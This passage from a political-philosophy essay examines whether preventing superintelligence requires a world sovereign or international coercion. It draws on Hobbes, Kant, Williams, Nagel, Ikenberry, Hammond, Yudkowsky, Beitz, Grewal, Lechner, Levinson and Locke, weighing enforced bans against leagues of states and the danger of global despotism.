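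President Trump revoked one of Coeckelbergh's three examples, the American executive order, in January 2025. This is a small point in favour of the Hobbesian version, because a country can drop its own rules whenever it decides they are slowing it down. Coeckelbergh's remedy is much milder than Hobbes's. He proposes a mixture of agencies, councils and agreements, and cites aviation and nuclear energy to show that states will accept global rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which he mentions as a model, inspects states that have agreed to inspection and reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

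Someone who wants more than this but less than a world state might propose an authority that is sovereign only over AI. Hobbes's argument in chapter 18 that the powers of government belong together counts against this. To stop a determined great power from building superintelligence, the authority would need armed force greater than that power's, and money to pay for it. A body with the strongest army in the world and its own taxes could extend its rule beyond AI whenever it chose.

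### Who creates the sovereign

Hobbes says a sovereign can be created by agreement or by conquest, and his followers have trouble applying either to the whole world. Agreement has worked on a small scale. Rolf argues that when France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel under a common High Authority in 1951, they acted much as Hobbes's frightened individuals do, because two wars had shown them that none could protect its people alone. He doubts that the whole world will follow. A global authority would benefit weak states most and require strong states to give up the most, so the states whose consent matters most have the least reason to give it. The same would hold for an AI authority, because a state that leads the race and expects to win would give up the most.

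Bull points out that Hobbes's theory gives no good reason to resist a world government established by conquest. If a conqueror were close to ruling the world and other governments could no longer protect anyone, the theory would require individuals to submit. Hobbes gives people no reason to prefer their own sovereign to a foreign one, and the usual grounds for resisting a would-be world ruler, such as the balance of power or a nation's right to independence, have no place in his theory.

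It doesn't follow that anyone may attempt the conquest. The duty to obey a conqueror begins only when people accept his protection, and until then everyone he attacks may fight back. Hobbes told the Fool that nobody can reasonably expect to succeed in seizing a crown. The same is true of seizing the world, and because several states have nuclear weapons, the attempt could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a similar objection to Saint-Pierre in 1756, arguing that only a revolution could establish the proposed league of Europe, and that it might do more harm in a moment than it would prevent for ages. The political theorist Luis Cabrera says the same of rapid integration for the sake of nuclear safety, where the cure "may well be worse than the disease" (quoted in Pavković 2015, *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation*).

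The lesser evil argument, which compares the harm a state does with the harm it prevents, supports the same conclusion. For a world sovereign, the harms to count include a war of conquest, the chance that it fails, and the risk of a world despotism that nobody could escape. Russell thought his threat was defensible because he expected the Soviets to yield without a fight. If he was wrong, millions of people would have died for a government that might not have lasted.

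Hobbes's theory is hardest to accept when conquest would be easy. A state or company that reached superintelligence well before anyone else might be able to disarm the rest of the world with little bloodshed. If it then kept the peace, everyone would be obliged to obey it under the protection principle, whatever they thought of how it gained power.

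## The case that liberal order depends on coercion

Many liberals agree with Hobbes that people need someone who can make them keep the rules, and they think freedom depends on this enforcement too. But liberals deny that a conqueror earns obedience just by keeping the peace, so they add conditions about who may coerce and on what terms. Their argument need not lead to a world sovereign, because many separate governments might share the task of coercion.

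Within a country, a liberal order lets people live as they choose under laws that bind everyone. Between countries, it is a system open to trade in which governments mostly follow agreed rules.

### Coercion that protects freedom

Kant, in *The Science of Right*, a work of 1797 now better known as the *Doctrine of Right*, starts from a single right that every human being has from birth. This is the right to be independent of another person's compelling will, as far as that independence can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. An action is right if it leaves the same freedom to everybody else, and wrong if it does not. His argument about coercion then takes only a paragraph:

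1. A wrongful action hinders somebody's freedom under universal law.
2. Resisting a hindrance to something helps to bring that thing about.
3. Coercion that blocks a wrongful action resists a hindrance to freedom.
4. Therefore such coercion is consistent with everyone's freedom under universal law.

If a man locks his neighbour in a cellar, the police who break down the door take away his power to keep her there, but that power was never consistent with her freedom. Kant concludes that having a right includes the authority to compel others to respect it. A creditor may have his debtor forced to pay without first convincing him that reason requires it. Only outward behaviour matters here, so a person may wish to destroy other people's freedom as long as he does not act on the wish. Under a ban on superintelligence, a developer could likewise go on believing that the technology would be a blessing,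 and would break the law only if it tried to build it.

This argument works well for the cellar door, where the police only stop the wrong. But governments also tax people who have wronged nobody, inspect buildings where nothing illegal is going on, and punish offenders after the harm is done, when there is nothing left to hinder. Kant needs the rest of his theory to justify these powers.

Kant argues from the state of nature, which in his version is less bloody than in Hobbes's and may contain families and even provisional property. But each person does what seems right to him, and when two honest people disagree over a boundary, no judge has authority to settle it. Whichever of them enforces his own opinion imposes his private will on the other. Kant infers that people who cannot avoid dealing with one another have a duty to leave this condition and live under common laws, and that they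 may force one another to do so. The duty does not depend on anyone's agreement, so the patient who has refused treatment, a serious problem for hypothetical consent, is less of a problem for Kant.

Kant's reason would hold even among people who did not fear each other, and it applies fairly well to disputes over AI. Two careful laboratories can sincerely disagree about whether a model is safe to train. Without a common judge, whichever laboratory goes ahead imposes its own estimate of the danger on everyone else.

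Kant limits the coercion he defends. He argues that only the united will of the people may make law, because a decision that everyone makes for everyone can wrong nobody, though he denies the vote to women, servants and apprentices, among others. He also holds that people are born equal, meaning that nobody may bind another person to more than that person could bind him to in return. A state that banned superintelligence abroad while its own laboratories carried on would violate this principle.

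Kant also rejects the idea that danger alone can make coercion lawful. His example is a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. A court could not usefully punish him, because the threat of later execution cannot outweigh the certainty of drowning now. But he has still done wrong, and for Kant no necessity can make a wrong lawful. This counts against the simple form of the lesser evil argument, in which saving a great many lives is enough to justify stopping a developer. For Kant, the developer must be wronging someone, and it would take further argument to show that exposing people to a disputed risk wrongs them.

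Kant proposed only a voluntary federation of states, but one passage in his work supports coercion. He says that in the state of nature nobody has to wait for actual hostility, and that a person may compel those who threaten him by their nature. Read as advice to governments, this would let any state attack any rival it distrusted.

### What a ruler owes the people it coerces

The English philosopher Bernard Williams distrusted political theories that, like Kant's, begin with moral principles and then apply them to governments. He began closer to Hobbes, with the "first" political question of how to secure "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation". Matt Sleat explains that Williams called it first because a society must answer it before it can attend to anything else, and must keep answering it.

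People want a state to save them from terror, but states can also terrorize people. Williams therefore held every state to what he called the Basic Legitimation Demand, which requires it to be able to offer a justification of its power to each person it claims to rule. His example of failure was Sparta, which treated the Helots, a subject population, as an enemy inside its borders. The Spartans could not tell a Helot why he should not revolt. Williams thought that in such a case one group is at war with another, even if order results.

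Williams added that people's acceptance does not count if the power in question produced it. This separates him sharply from Hobbes, who thought conquered people were bound by their submission. Williams did not require everyone to be convinced, since some bandits and fanatics will always reject any justification. He let the standard vary with time and place, but believed that only a broadly liberal state could meet it in the modern world.

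A government that orders a company on its own territory to stop training a model can try to meet this demand by publishing its reasons and letting the company challenge the order in court. By contrast, a coalition that destroys a data centre in a country outside its treaty does not claim to govern the people there. In Williams's terms, it is fighting them. It might be able to justify the attack as self-defence, but not by appealing to a state's authority over its subjects.

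### Unjust power before just power

In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel accepts that people everywhere have human rights and that the rich owe some relief to the desperate. But he argues that stronger demands, such as fair shares of wealth, arise only among people under a single coercive authority that acts in all their names. Such an authority forces people to obey laws made in their name, so it owes each of them a justification for the inequalities those laws create. Trade agreements create no such obligation in his view, because they are bargains between governments, each pursuing its own interests. If Hobbes was right about justice and sovereignty, Nagel writes, "the idea of global justice without a world government is a chimera".

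The more original part of the essay is about how such an authority might arise. Nagel thinks that someone usually concentrates power for his own purposes, and only then do the people he rules demand legitimacy and a say in how he uses it. For example, the thirteen American states could agree on a union only by protecting slavery. Lincoln later fought to preserve that union because he knew that any progress towards equality depended on its central power. Nagel expects something similar beyond the state, where "the path from anarchy to justice must go through injustice". It would most likely begin with global institutions that are plainly unfair and tolerable to the strongest states, which would give people institutions worth taking over.

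An AI authority that the United States and China set up to suit themselves would be an institution of this kind. But Nagel offers the sequence as speculation, and it gives only weak support for building such an authority. He describes how just institutions arose where they did, and does not count the unjust ones that stayed unjust. Slavery outlasted the American founding by more than seventy years. Past rulers also often gave way because they needed their subjects' taxes, labour and military service, and an authority in sole control of the most capable AI might need none of these.

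Sen (2017), in *Ethics and the Foundation of Global Justice*, objects to Nagel's starting point. Anyone who says that a state would promote justice must already have some idea of what justice is, so the idea cannot depend on the state. His best example is again slavery, since abolitionists could show that ending it would reduce injustice without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like. People can argue across borders in the same way, as they did over the invasion of Iraq. Sen grants that a global sovereign might greatly help justice, but argues that justice makes sense without one.

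Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, also reply to Nagel, arguing that bodies such as the World Trade Organization already give rise to demands that go beyond humanitarian relief, even if they fall short of what fellow citizens owe each other. Nagel had considered and rejected a sliding scale of this sort because these bodies act for governments, not individuals. Attila Mraz argues instead that if people have good reasons to leave the state of nature, the same reasons favour setting up a global coercive authority, to which Nagel's full standards of justice would apply. This argument makes it harder to treat the lack of a world state as a simple fact that excuses rich countries from those standards.

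### A leading state that binds itself

A very powerful state can supply some of the missing authority. The political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the United States did this after the Second World War. A hegemon, a state strong enough to lead the others and set the terms, could use its power to build an empire, but Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) explains why it might prefer to bind itself by rules. Without rules, it must constantly display and use its power, and it never knows what other states will do next. Accepting rules makes their behavior more predictable. Weaker states go along because they get security, open markets and a chance to influence what the hegemon does, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Summer Reading* (2011) calls "voice opportunities".

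Between 1944 and 1951 the United States and its partners set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and NATO. *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of Ikenberry's book, describes the result as a hierarchy with liberal characteristics. It compares the governments of Western Europe, and later East Asia, to Hobbes's individuals because they voluntarily handed power to Washington.

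The comparison is loose. Betts notes in *Institutional imperialism*, a review of the book, that Hobbes's sovereign has absolute authority. Ikenberry's hegemon, by contrast, gets others to follow by accepting limits. Some of the consent also came from occupied countries. Japan signed its security treaty with the United States in September 1951, on the same day as the peace treaty that would end the occupation. Liberals should see a problem with consent given under occupation, though Hobbes would not have.

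A hegemon can also stop binding itself whenever it likes. According to *Soft Sells*, a critical essay on Ikenberry in The Nation, his central claim is that a hegemon creates legitimacy by proposing rules that it also submits to. The United States has a mixed record of submitting to rules. It declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, stayed out of the International Criminal Court, and invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorization. Ikenberry concedes that after September 2001 the country resisted the restraints of its own order, and that rising powers complain that nobody elected it. His remedy is a new bargain in which more states share authority.

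In Ikenberry's theory, a leading state has more reason to accept rules when it expects its lead to shrink, because the rules will protect it later. If its leaders believed that superintelligence would make the lead permanent, they would have much less reason to accept them. They would be more likely to accept them if they doubted that they would win the race to build it, or if they feared the technology.

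### AI and the strength of liberal states

All these arguments assume governments that can keep order at home. Samuel Hammond, an economist, doubts that liberal governments will do so as easily once AI is cheap and widespread. In *AI and Leviathan*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation (2023), Hammond imagines a breakthrough that gives everyone cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could give up on privacy, line their houses and underwear with lead, or ban the glasses and create an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everyone's eyewear. They could not trust each other to leave the glasses at home, because each person gains by wearing them whatever the rest do. Hammond thinks AI already resembles the glasses, since it can reconstruct people's movements from how they disturb a Wi-Fi signal.

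The second part of *AI and Leviathan* restates Hobbes in terms of negative externalities, which is what economists call the harm that one person's actions impose on others. Hammond argues that the more harm people can do simply by living side by side, the more a society tends towards either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. Individual rights and the rule of law developed alongside strong central governments that could tax and administer. Hammond borrows Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's picture of a "narrow corridor" between despotism and a state too weak to protect anyone, with Switzerland inside the corridor and Afghanistan outside it.

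Technology can move a country within it. Hammond cites work by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the United States federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. AI will make monitoring far cheaper. Hammond nevertheless expects liberal governments to lose ground, because private firms adopt AI faster and the constitution restrains officials more than employers. Governments that notice they are losing control may then clamp down. Hammond cites airport security after September 2001 as a warning. Fear of flying plausibly caused about 1,600 extra deaths on American roads within a year, and the new controls remained after the fear had passed.

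Hammond says none of this is an argument for pausing AI. He thinks governments should adopt AI themselves, drop the functions it makes obsolete, and encourage defensive technology, so that people can adapt to the glasses without needing the inspectors.

### Lawful force and a ban on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky also believes that freedom rests on state power, and wants to use that power to stop superintelligence everywhere. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has drafted a treaty to that end. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) acknowledges that the proposed law is an invocation of force, but distinguishes the force of a well-run state from that of a bandit. People can predict the state's force and avoid it by obeying, and it comes from a short list of sources whose rules they can learn. Someone who pays his taxes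 knows that nobody will shoot him over them, while a bandit's victim has no such assurance. Yudkowsky admits that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two thirds of his harvest, but thinks it matters a great deal to the peasant that he can stay safe by doing so.

The ban has to hold everywhere because a superintelligence built in Iceland would also kill people far away. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5 per cent of the victims. So if diplomacy fails, the signatories must be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, even one in North Korea. Yudkowsky wants them to say so clearly in advance, because wars have begun when a ruler misread a polite warning.

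Yudkowsky wrote the essay after someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and much of it argues against such attacks. He considers them wrong, but argues mainly that they don't work. If an attack removed one executive or researcher, he says, another would take his place, and the public would turn against the cause. Desperation would not make the attacks work, just as it would not make killing puppies cure a child's cancer.

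That argument would fail for anyone who believed that a single laboratory was indispensable. Kant offers a stronger one, which holds whether or not an attack works. Where courts and legislatures exist, a person who attacks a developer acts as judge in his own case and puts his private will in place of the law.

A commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but denied that this difference separates states from everyone else. Parliament fought Charles I in the name of norms that the Crown was violating, and plenty of governments use force capriciously. The correction is fair. Whether force is lawful in Yudkowsky's sense depends on how people use it, so if a group of states bombed data centres without settled rules, their force would not be lawful.

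Even with settled rules, an airstrike only partly fits the description. The government that receives the warning can predict and avoid the strike, but a night guard at the data centre may know nothing about it and have no way to prevent it.

Opponents often say that enforcing such a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky answers that some people in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about stopping every country from building nuclear weapons, and that governments slowed the spread of those weapons for decades without a tyranny. Most people would hardly notice a law against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips into a secret data centre. The nuclear precedent is a good one as long as building dangerous AI takes that much equipment. If dangerous AI became cheap to build, the enforcers would have to watch far more people, and the ban would come closer to Bostrom's world of universal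 surveillance.

### Which coercion liberal order needs

Hammond and Yudkowsky agree that liberal order needs coercion but disagree about whether anyone should use it to halt AI, so their shared premise cannot settle that question. Anyone who argues for a particular enforcing body also has to show that the danger is real, that this body could prevent it, and that less coercive measures would not work.

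Coercion is not sufficient for a liberal order, as North Korea shows. Predictable coercion is not sufficient either. Under apartheid, a black South African could usually avoid arrest by carrying his pass and staying in the areas it allowed. He knew the rule and who enforced it, but nobody could have justified the rule to him.

The claim that coercion is necessary is much stronger, at least inside a country, where some people will break any law that nobody enforces. But it does not follow that governments need a coercive power above them. The European Union has no army to compel its members, and national courts apply the judgments of its Court of Justice. Central bankers meeting in Basel agree by consensus how much capital banks should hold, and each country then enforces the standard under its own law. In both cases, the coercion comes from national governments.

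A more modest claim is that an international enforcer would merely help, as Sen thinks a global sovereign might help the cause of justice. In that case, people have to weigh its benefits against the harm it would do, including the wars it might start, and compare it with less harmful arrangements. Governments that agreed on a limit could each impose it on their own developers, much as they do with banks. They would need to coerce one another only if a government sheltered a developer that the rest had agreed to stop.

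## The case for restraint without a world sovereign

Governments that each enforce a common limit on their own territory have nobody above them to make them keep it. Hobbes saw value in such arrangements, although many readers take him to have shown that they are worthless. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan* he calls leagues between commonwealths lawful and "profitable for the time they last", though he distrusts leagues among the subjects of one commonwealth. Several later writers argue that law, interest and alliance can bind states with no common ruler, and some of them claim Hobbes's support.

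### Hobbes on sovereigns and their neighbours

In chapter 13 of Leviathan, Hobbes compares kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. The weapons are the forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers, and the eyes are their spies. He calls this a posture of war, but says it does not lead to the misery of individuals without a government, because sovereigns "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". Soldiers at the border let farmers keep ploughing instead of each having to guard his own field, as they would without a government.

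Sovereigns also have rules to follow, since Hobbes treats the law of nations as the law of nature. But at the end of chapter 30 of *Leviathan* he adds that this law binds them only in conscience, because no court can hear a complaint against them. For Hobbes, such a rule requires less than one that binds in action. A sovereign must want peace and be ready to keep the rules when others will, but he need not keep them if doing so would leave his country open to attack.

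One of the laws of nature in chapter 15 gives safe conduct to people who mediate peace, much as diplomatic immunity does now. Bull thinks Hobbes's articles of peace contain most of the basic rules of coexistence that states have relied on ever since. He also stresses that Hobbes saw these articles as prudent rules for survival, not as law between states, because law is a sovereign's command and states have no common government.

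In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes calls peace between states only "a breathing time", in which each side judges its safety by the other's forces and plans and pays little attention to treaties. A ruler therefore needs spies, whom Hobbes compares to the threads that signal to a spider when to come out of its hole. The ruler also needs soldiers, ships, forts and money, all collected before the danger arrives, and breaks the law of nature if he neglects them. Hobbes advises against war for profit. He admits that Rome and Athens grew rich by it, but compares it to dice, at which many people lose their estates and few improve them.

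Hobbes ends his advice on defence by telling rulers to reduce the power of any foreigners they suspect, "whether by sleight, or force". Classics of Strategy's *Thomas Hobbes, On the Citizen (1642)*, an introduction to the book, concludes that the spirit of this advice strongly favours striking first. Hobbes excuses violence and fraud only when a state needs them for its protection, and he condemns the Romans as predators, but each ruler still decides for himself whom to suspect. If a government believed its rival was close to a decisive weapon, Hobbes would permit it to attack, and arguably tell it to. Anyone who uses Hobbes to argue that states can live in peace without a sovereign therefore needs a reason to think they would seldom be so afraid.

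### How states differ from persons

Bull's reason is that states are harder to destroy than individuals. Spinoza had already observed that a man must sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a commonwealth can always keep someone on watch. States can also recover from severe defeats. Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806 and stripped it of about half its territory the next year, but in 1815 the Prussian army helped to beat him at Waterloo. Even when a state is destroyed, most of its people usually survive. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795, but Poles refounded it in 1918. A government that expects to survive a first attack can wait to see what its neighbour intends, which Hobbes's frightened individual cannot safely do.

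Bull argues that the all-powerful governments Hobbes recommends for ending civil war make peace between countries harder to achieve, and that Hobbes accepted this because he thought civil war was worse.

Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1999), a book first published in 1979, attacks the domestic analogy more systematically. He is arguing with sceptics who hold that moral rules cannot bind states, because no state can trust the others to follow them. According to Beitz, relations between states resemble Hobbes's state of nature only if four things are true:

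1. The only actors are states.
2. States have roughly equal power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
3. Each state can run its internal affairs independently of what the others do.
4. Without a superior power, no state can rely on the others to keep rules of cooperation.

Beitz thinks all four are false. Multinational companies and officials of different governments who share an interest act across borders, and both sometimes push their own governments to cooperate. Regional organizations have helped to settle disputes without violence. He concedes that such groups do not always favour peace, but Hobbes's isolated individuals have nothing like them.

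The second condition fails because states are so unequal in power. Luxembourg, for example, could not defeat the United States. Hobbes needs equality partly to explain why it is dangerous for anyone to be the first to keep the rules. A much stronger party can take some steps towards cooperation without great risk, and Beitz suggests it may therefore have a duty to take them. The same reasoning applies to a state with a clear lead in AI, which could hold back for a while without falling behind. However, its lead also gives it less reason to want a common limit.

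The oil embargo of 1973 counts against the third condition, because it showed how far decisions in one group of countries could disrupt daily life in another. Governments already rely on each other to deliver the post and let airliners through, which counts against the fourth. Cooperation on post and air travel is easy because a state gains little by cheating. These examples show that cooperation is possible without a common ruler, but not how much of it would survive a race for military advantage.

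Hobbes's account of authorization supplies another difference between states and individuals. A person acts with his own body, but a state acts through subjects who authorized it in order to stay alive, and they need not obey a command that defeats that purpose. A sovereign therefore cannot risk his people in a war of every state against every state as freely as a person can risk his own body. In 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in dozens of French divisions refused to attack again, though most were still willing to hold their trenches.

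Subjects' freedom to refuse dangerous service is a real but narrow check on the sovereign. Hobbes allows no refusal when the country's defence needs everyone, and rulers can describe most wars as defence. The check also depends on the sovereign needing many people's help. An AI project needs far fewer willing people than an infantry assault, and those working on it may see no danger to themselves.

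### Well-governed states as the road to peace

Bull argues that international anarchy is tolerable, but Hobbes claimed in *De Cive* to have found the "royal road to peace". David Singh Grewal takes this promise seriously in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016). He argues that Hobbes could have imagined a world state, because any educated European knew that Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed to rule the whole earth. In Grewal's view, Hobbes thought a world state was unnecessary because he expected the founding of well-ordered commonwealths to end both civil and foreign war by itself.

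Grewal finds the mechanism in Hobbes's psychology. In *The Elements of Law*, an early work, Hobbes defines a person's power as the amount by which it exceeds someone else's, and he explains the passions as responses to such differences. Glory, for example, is the pleasure of imagining oneself more powerful than a rival. A sovereign who makes his subjects equal removes the differences that cause glory and leaves room for gentler passions such as charity. People changed in this way would not want wars of conquest. They would also seldom need to strike first, since their state could watch its neighbours and fortify its borders. If every country were like this, a world sovereign would be unnecessary.

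A passage in Hobbes's late dialogue on the English common law seems to contradict this reading. A speaker says that two nations cannot expect lasting peace because no common power can punish their injustice. Realists often quote this as Hobbes's own opinion, but Grewal points out that the speaker is the lawyer, whose views Hobbes wrote the dialogue to discredit. The lawyer then proposes that the clergy teach people obedience, which would be odd for Hobbes to want after a lifetime of quarrels with them. This is a fair reason not to rely much on the passage, although its first half is close to what Hobbes says in his own voice in *Leviathan*.

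Grewal admits that his reconstruction is speculative, because Hobbes never describes a world made up of such states. The reconstruction is also harder to apply to monarchies, because making subjects equal to one another does not make the king their equal. Grewal concedes that it is unclear whether a single ruler's passions would change, and a king who still loved glory could start wars for it.

Fear is a bigger problem, because in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* even modest people attack, since they cannot tell who else is modest. Grewal's states avoid this only while they can see threats coming and defend themselves in time. Hobbes also predicts in *De Cive* that a true science of politics would bring secure peace, except for conflicts over space as population grows, and in chapter 30 of *Leviathan* he says that once the world is too full "the last remedy of all is war". He seems to have expected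 that even well-governed states would fight over something they needed and could not share. Two governments might come to see the lead in superintelligence that way, even if neither cared much for glory.

### Kant's league and Lechner's defence of anarchy

Kant also hoped that better states would make a peaceful world, but he wanted an institution to join them, at first a strong one. Murray Forsyth, in *Thomas Hobbes and the External Relations of States* (1979), notes that Kant began by assuming that the unsociability that drives people into states also operates between states, and so proposed an international federation modelled on a state. Kant gradually came to see that a federation of states would have to differ from a state.

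In *Toward Perpetual Peace* Kant gave his voluntary league of republics no power to compel its members, for two reasons. First, he thought a world state would be too large to govern effectively, so it would turn into a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. Second, he thought a state's neighbours have no right to impose their constitution on it, because it already has a lawful one. By contrast, people may force a man out of the state of nature because he has no lawful order to lose.

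Kant relies on the character of the member states to keep the peace. Citizens who would have to fight in a war and pay for it will think hard before agreeing to one, while a king can declare war without giving up any of his pleasures. The evidence since then partly supports him. Grewal cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who called the peace between democracies the closest thing to an empirical law in international relations. He also cites Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, who found that countries in the middle of becoming democracies are more prone to war than stable autocracies are. Even where voters' caution prevents war, it may not restrain AI development, because voters suffer from a war quickly, while a dangerous AI programme may bring them jobs and cheaper services for years before it harms anyone.

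Kant wrote that reason requires states to form a world republic, but he offered the league as a substitute because they refuse to. Silviya Lechner's *Hobbesian Internationalism* (2019) discusses this tension as the "sovereignty dilemma", a term from Katrin Flikschuh. Each state must leave the state of nature and join a state of states if Kant's reasoning about persons applies to states too. But a state that submits to a higher authority is no longer sovereign. Lechner holds that sovereignty is a moral status as well as a legal one, and that states can keep it only under anarchy. She concludes that the proper international authority is a peaceful league of republics whose duties to one another come from their covenants.

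A Hobbesian will doubt that such covenants can hold without a power to enforce them. In her reply to critics of the book, Lechner answers W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz, who holds that people seeking power for selfish ends must end up at war. She points out that people can want power for many purposes, including helping others, so we can't predict how they will act just from the fact that they want it. In her view, the trouble with the state of nature is that people judge differently, have no common standard to appeal to, and get in one another's way. The internet is a state of nature in this sense, though its users don't need to fear violent death there.

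Lechner's reply also weakens Grewal's case. She observes that Hobbes dropped the comparative definition of power by the time he wrote *Leviathan*, where he defines power as a person's present means to some future good. If so, the psychology Grewal depends on may belong mainly to the earlier book.

Another critic, Oliver Eberl, complained that Lechner had left out the modern state's record of colonialism. She accepts that states took part in it, but argues that the expansion of markets drove it just as much. In her view, if states gave up their public authority over the world, the global market would determine who gets what, and people could not hold it to account as citizens. She grants that many actual states fail to protect the freedoms that justify having a state.

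Lechner shows that anarchy need not mean war, but she does less to show that a government will keep a covenant when breaking it would bring a great advantage. Her moral defence of sovereignty also has a limit that matters for AI, because a government that exposes people abroad to a deadly risk is already interfering with other states' power to protect their citizens. It therefore cannot easily object to interference on the ground that states should be left to govern themselves.

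### Law for states

Hobbes held that the sovereign makes the law and so cannot be subject to it. Daryl Levinson argues in *Law for Leviathan* (2024) that experience with both international and constitutional law has proved Hobbes wrong. International law is meant to bind states from outside, and constitutional law from within. Neither has an enforcer stronger than the state, yet most people do not regard constitutions as a sham. In 1952 the United States Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills. Truman returned them the same day, although he commanded the armed forces and the Court had no forces of its own.

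*Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of Levinson's book, describes two weaknesses that Levinson finds in law that governs states. The first is the difficulty of settling what the law requires. A king can announce it, but many bodies that share the authority to decide may never agree. The second is the difficulty of enforcement, because the bodies that declare the law have to work without the help of the people who control the army and the police, and often against them. A treaty limiting AI would have both weaknesses. Governments would have to agree on which systems were too dangerous to build, keep agreeing as the technology changed, and comply with what they had agreed.

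Levinson's comparison is useful against the claim that international law cannot be real law because nobody enforces it from above, since the same objection would rule out constitutional law too. But the comparison has limits. A president who defied the Supreme Court would have to reckon with Congress, voters and officials, many of whom are loyal to the same constitution, whereas a government that breaks a treaty may have the support of its own voters and officials.

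According to the review, Levinson still agrees with Hobbes that law works only if it makes its subjects do things they would not otherwise want to do, so he overlooks what authority can do without coercion. This criticism may be right about much of international law, which gives governments shared terms for arguing with one another even though they sometimes break it. But Levinson's test is better for a ban on superintelligence, because a ban that shaped the debate without stopping anyone from building superintelligence would have failed.

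### When a quarrel could kill everyone

Most of this case assumes that states, or at least their people, survive their quarrels. Farmers can keep working behind the frontier, a defeated state can recover as Prussia did, and governments can renegotiate a treaty that one of them has broken. But if a laboratory anywhere could build a system that killed everyone, frontiers would protect no one and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Defenders of a world sovereign can therefore accept every difference between states and persons that held when *Leviathan* was published in 1651, and reply that this technology would remove the differences that made a world sovereign unnecessary.

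The reply defeats Bull's argument as long as no state has a defence against such a system. A country facing one would be as exposed as Spinoza's sleeping man. The reply also removes Hobbes's reason for thinking that anarchy among sovereigns spares their subjects. Grewal regards the call for a world state in the nuclear age as a crude use of Hobbes. But the peaceful commonwealths he describes depend on good intelligence and strong borders, and neither would help much against an accident in someone else's data centre.

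As Levinson points out, states would still sometimes obey law that nobody could force on them, but some laws need more obedience than others. Trade law can work even if governments sometimes cheat, whereas a ban on a technology that could kill everyone might fail the first time anyone broke it. The same problem affects Beitz's fourth condition, because states usually learn to trust each other through repeated dealings in which a betrayal hurts but the betrayed state can respond the next time.

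Beitz's point about inequality still partly holds. Although everyone would be equally exposed to the system, not everyone could build it. As long as building it takes enormous quantities of specialized chips, a handful of governments could prevent it by restraining themselves and their own companies. A few parties can watch one another far more easily than Hobbes's multitude could. States also remain interdependent, which may even help, because advanced chips pass through suppliers in several countries, any of which can refuse to sell. Both advantages would shrink if the technology became cheap.

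Hobbes's individual gains safety by striking first, whereas a government that built a system which killed everyone would die with the rest. If all governments were convinced that building it would have this result, self-preservation would hold them back, and they would not need to trust each other or fear a sovereign. The danger comes from governments that doubt the risk, or think that they could control the system and their rivals could not. Those governments have the same reason to build first that Hobbes's individual has to strike first.

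Kant's objection to a world state does not depend on anyone surviving a war, so the reply does not answer it. A new danger does not make a universal government less likely to become a despotism. Most people would probably still choose despotism over extinction, but they would face that choice only if a league of states could not prevent the extinction.

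## The case against giving anyone the power to enforce restraint

Even if states could prevent a catastrophe only by giving someone power over them all, they would still have to consider what that authority might do to them. Some opponents object to any coercion of developers because they think a ban would be mistaken or unjust whoever imposed it. Others would accept coercion by an authority accountable to the people it ruled, but doubt that a body strong enough to stop a great power would be accountable to anyone. Elections, courts and narrow mandates can answer the second objection but not the first, which applies even to a ban passed by an elected parliament.

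### Locke's lion

Hobbes wants people to escape their dangerous neighbours by giving all their power to a sovereign whom nobody may lawfully resist. John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), ridicules this kind of bargain for supposing that people take care to avoid the harm polecats and foxes might do them, but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Locke's declared opponent was Robert Filmer, who traced the power of kings back to Adam. Scholars disagree about how far Locke also had Hobbes in mind, but the argument applies to Hobbes at least as well as to Filmer.

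Locke believes that everyone in the state of nature has a right to life, liberty and estate, and may judge and punish anyone who attacks them. Because people judge badly in their own cases, they set up governments to get known laws and impartial judges. But an absolute ruler is still the judge in his own case, so his subjects remain in the state of nature with him, and they have given up the means of defending themselves. Locke adds that a man exposed to the arbitrary power of one commander of 100,000 men is much worse off than a man exposed to that of 100,000 separate individuals, because the commander's will may be no better than anyone else's while his force is 100,000 times stronger.

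Locke objects to absolute power, but he accepts coercion by a limited government that its people may resist and replace. His theory could even support stopping a developer, because it lets anyone act against a person who attacks other people's lives. Michael Huemer rejects political authority altogether but reaches a similar position. He holds that a state has no more right to coerce than a private person does, but that a private person may use force against a serious threat. Someone who holds this view and opposes a ban has to argue that developers do not threaten others.

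Locke's comparison of other people to foxes and an absolute ruler to a lion also assumes that the foxes are a small danger. If a laboratory could kill everyone, a person might reasonably prefer the ruler. Locke's supporters can answer that history is full of tyrants and contains no superintelligence, so people should be more confident about the danger of tyranny than about the danger of superintelligence.

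### A despotism with no outside

Some of Locke's subjects could at least emigrate. Under a world government they would have nowhere to go.

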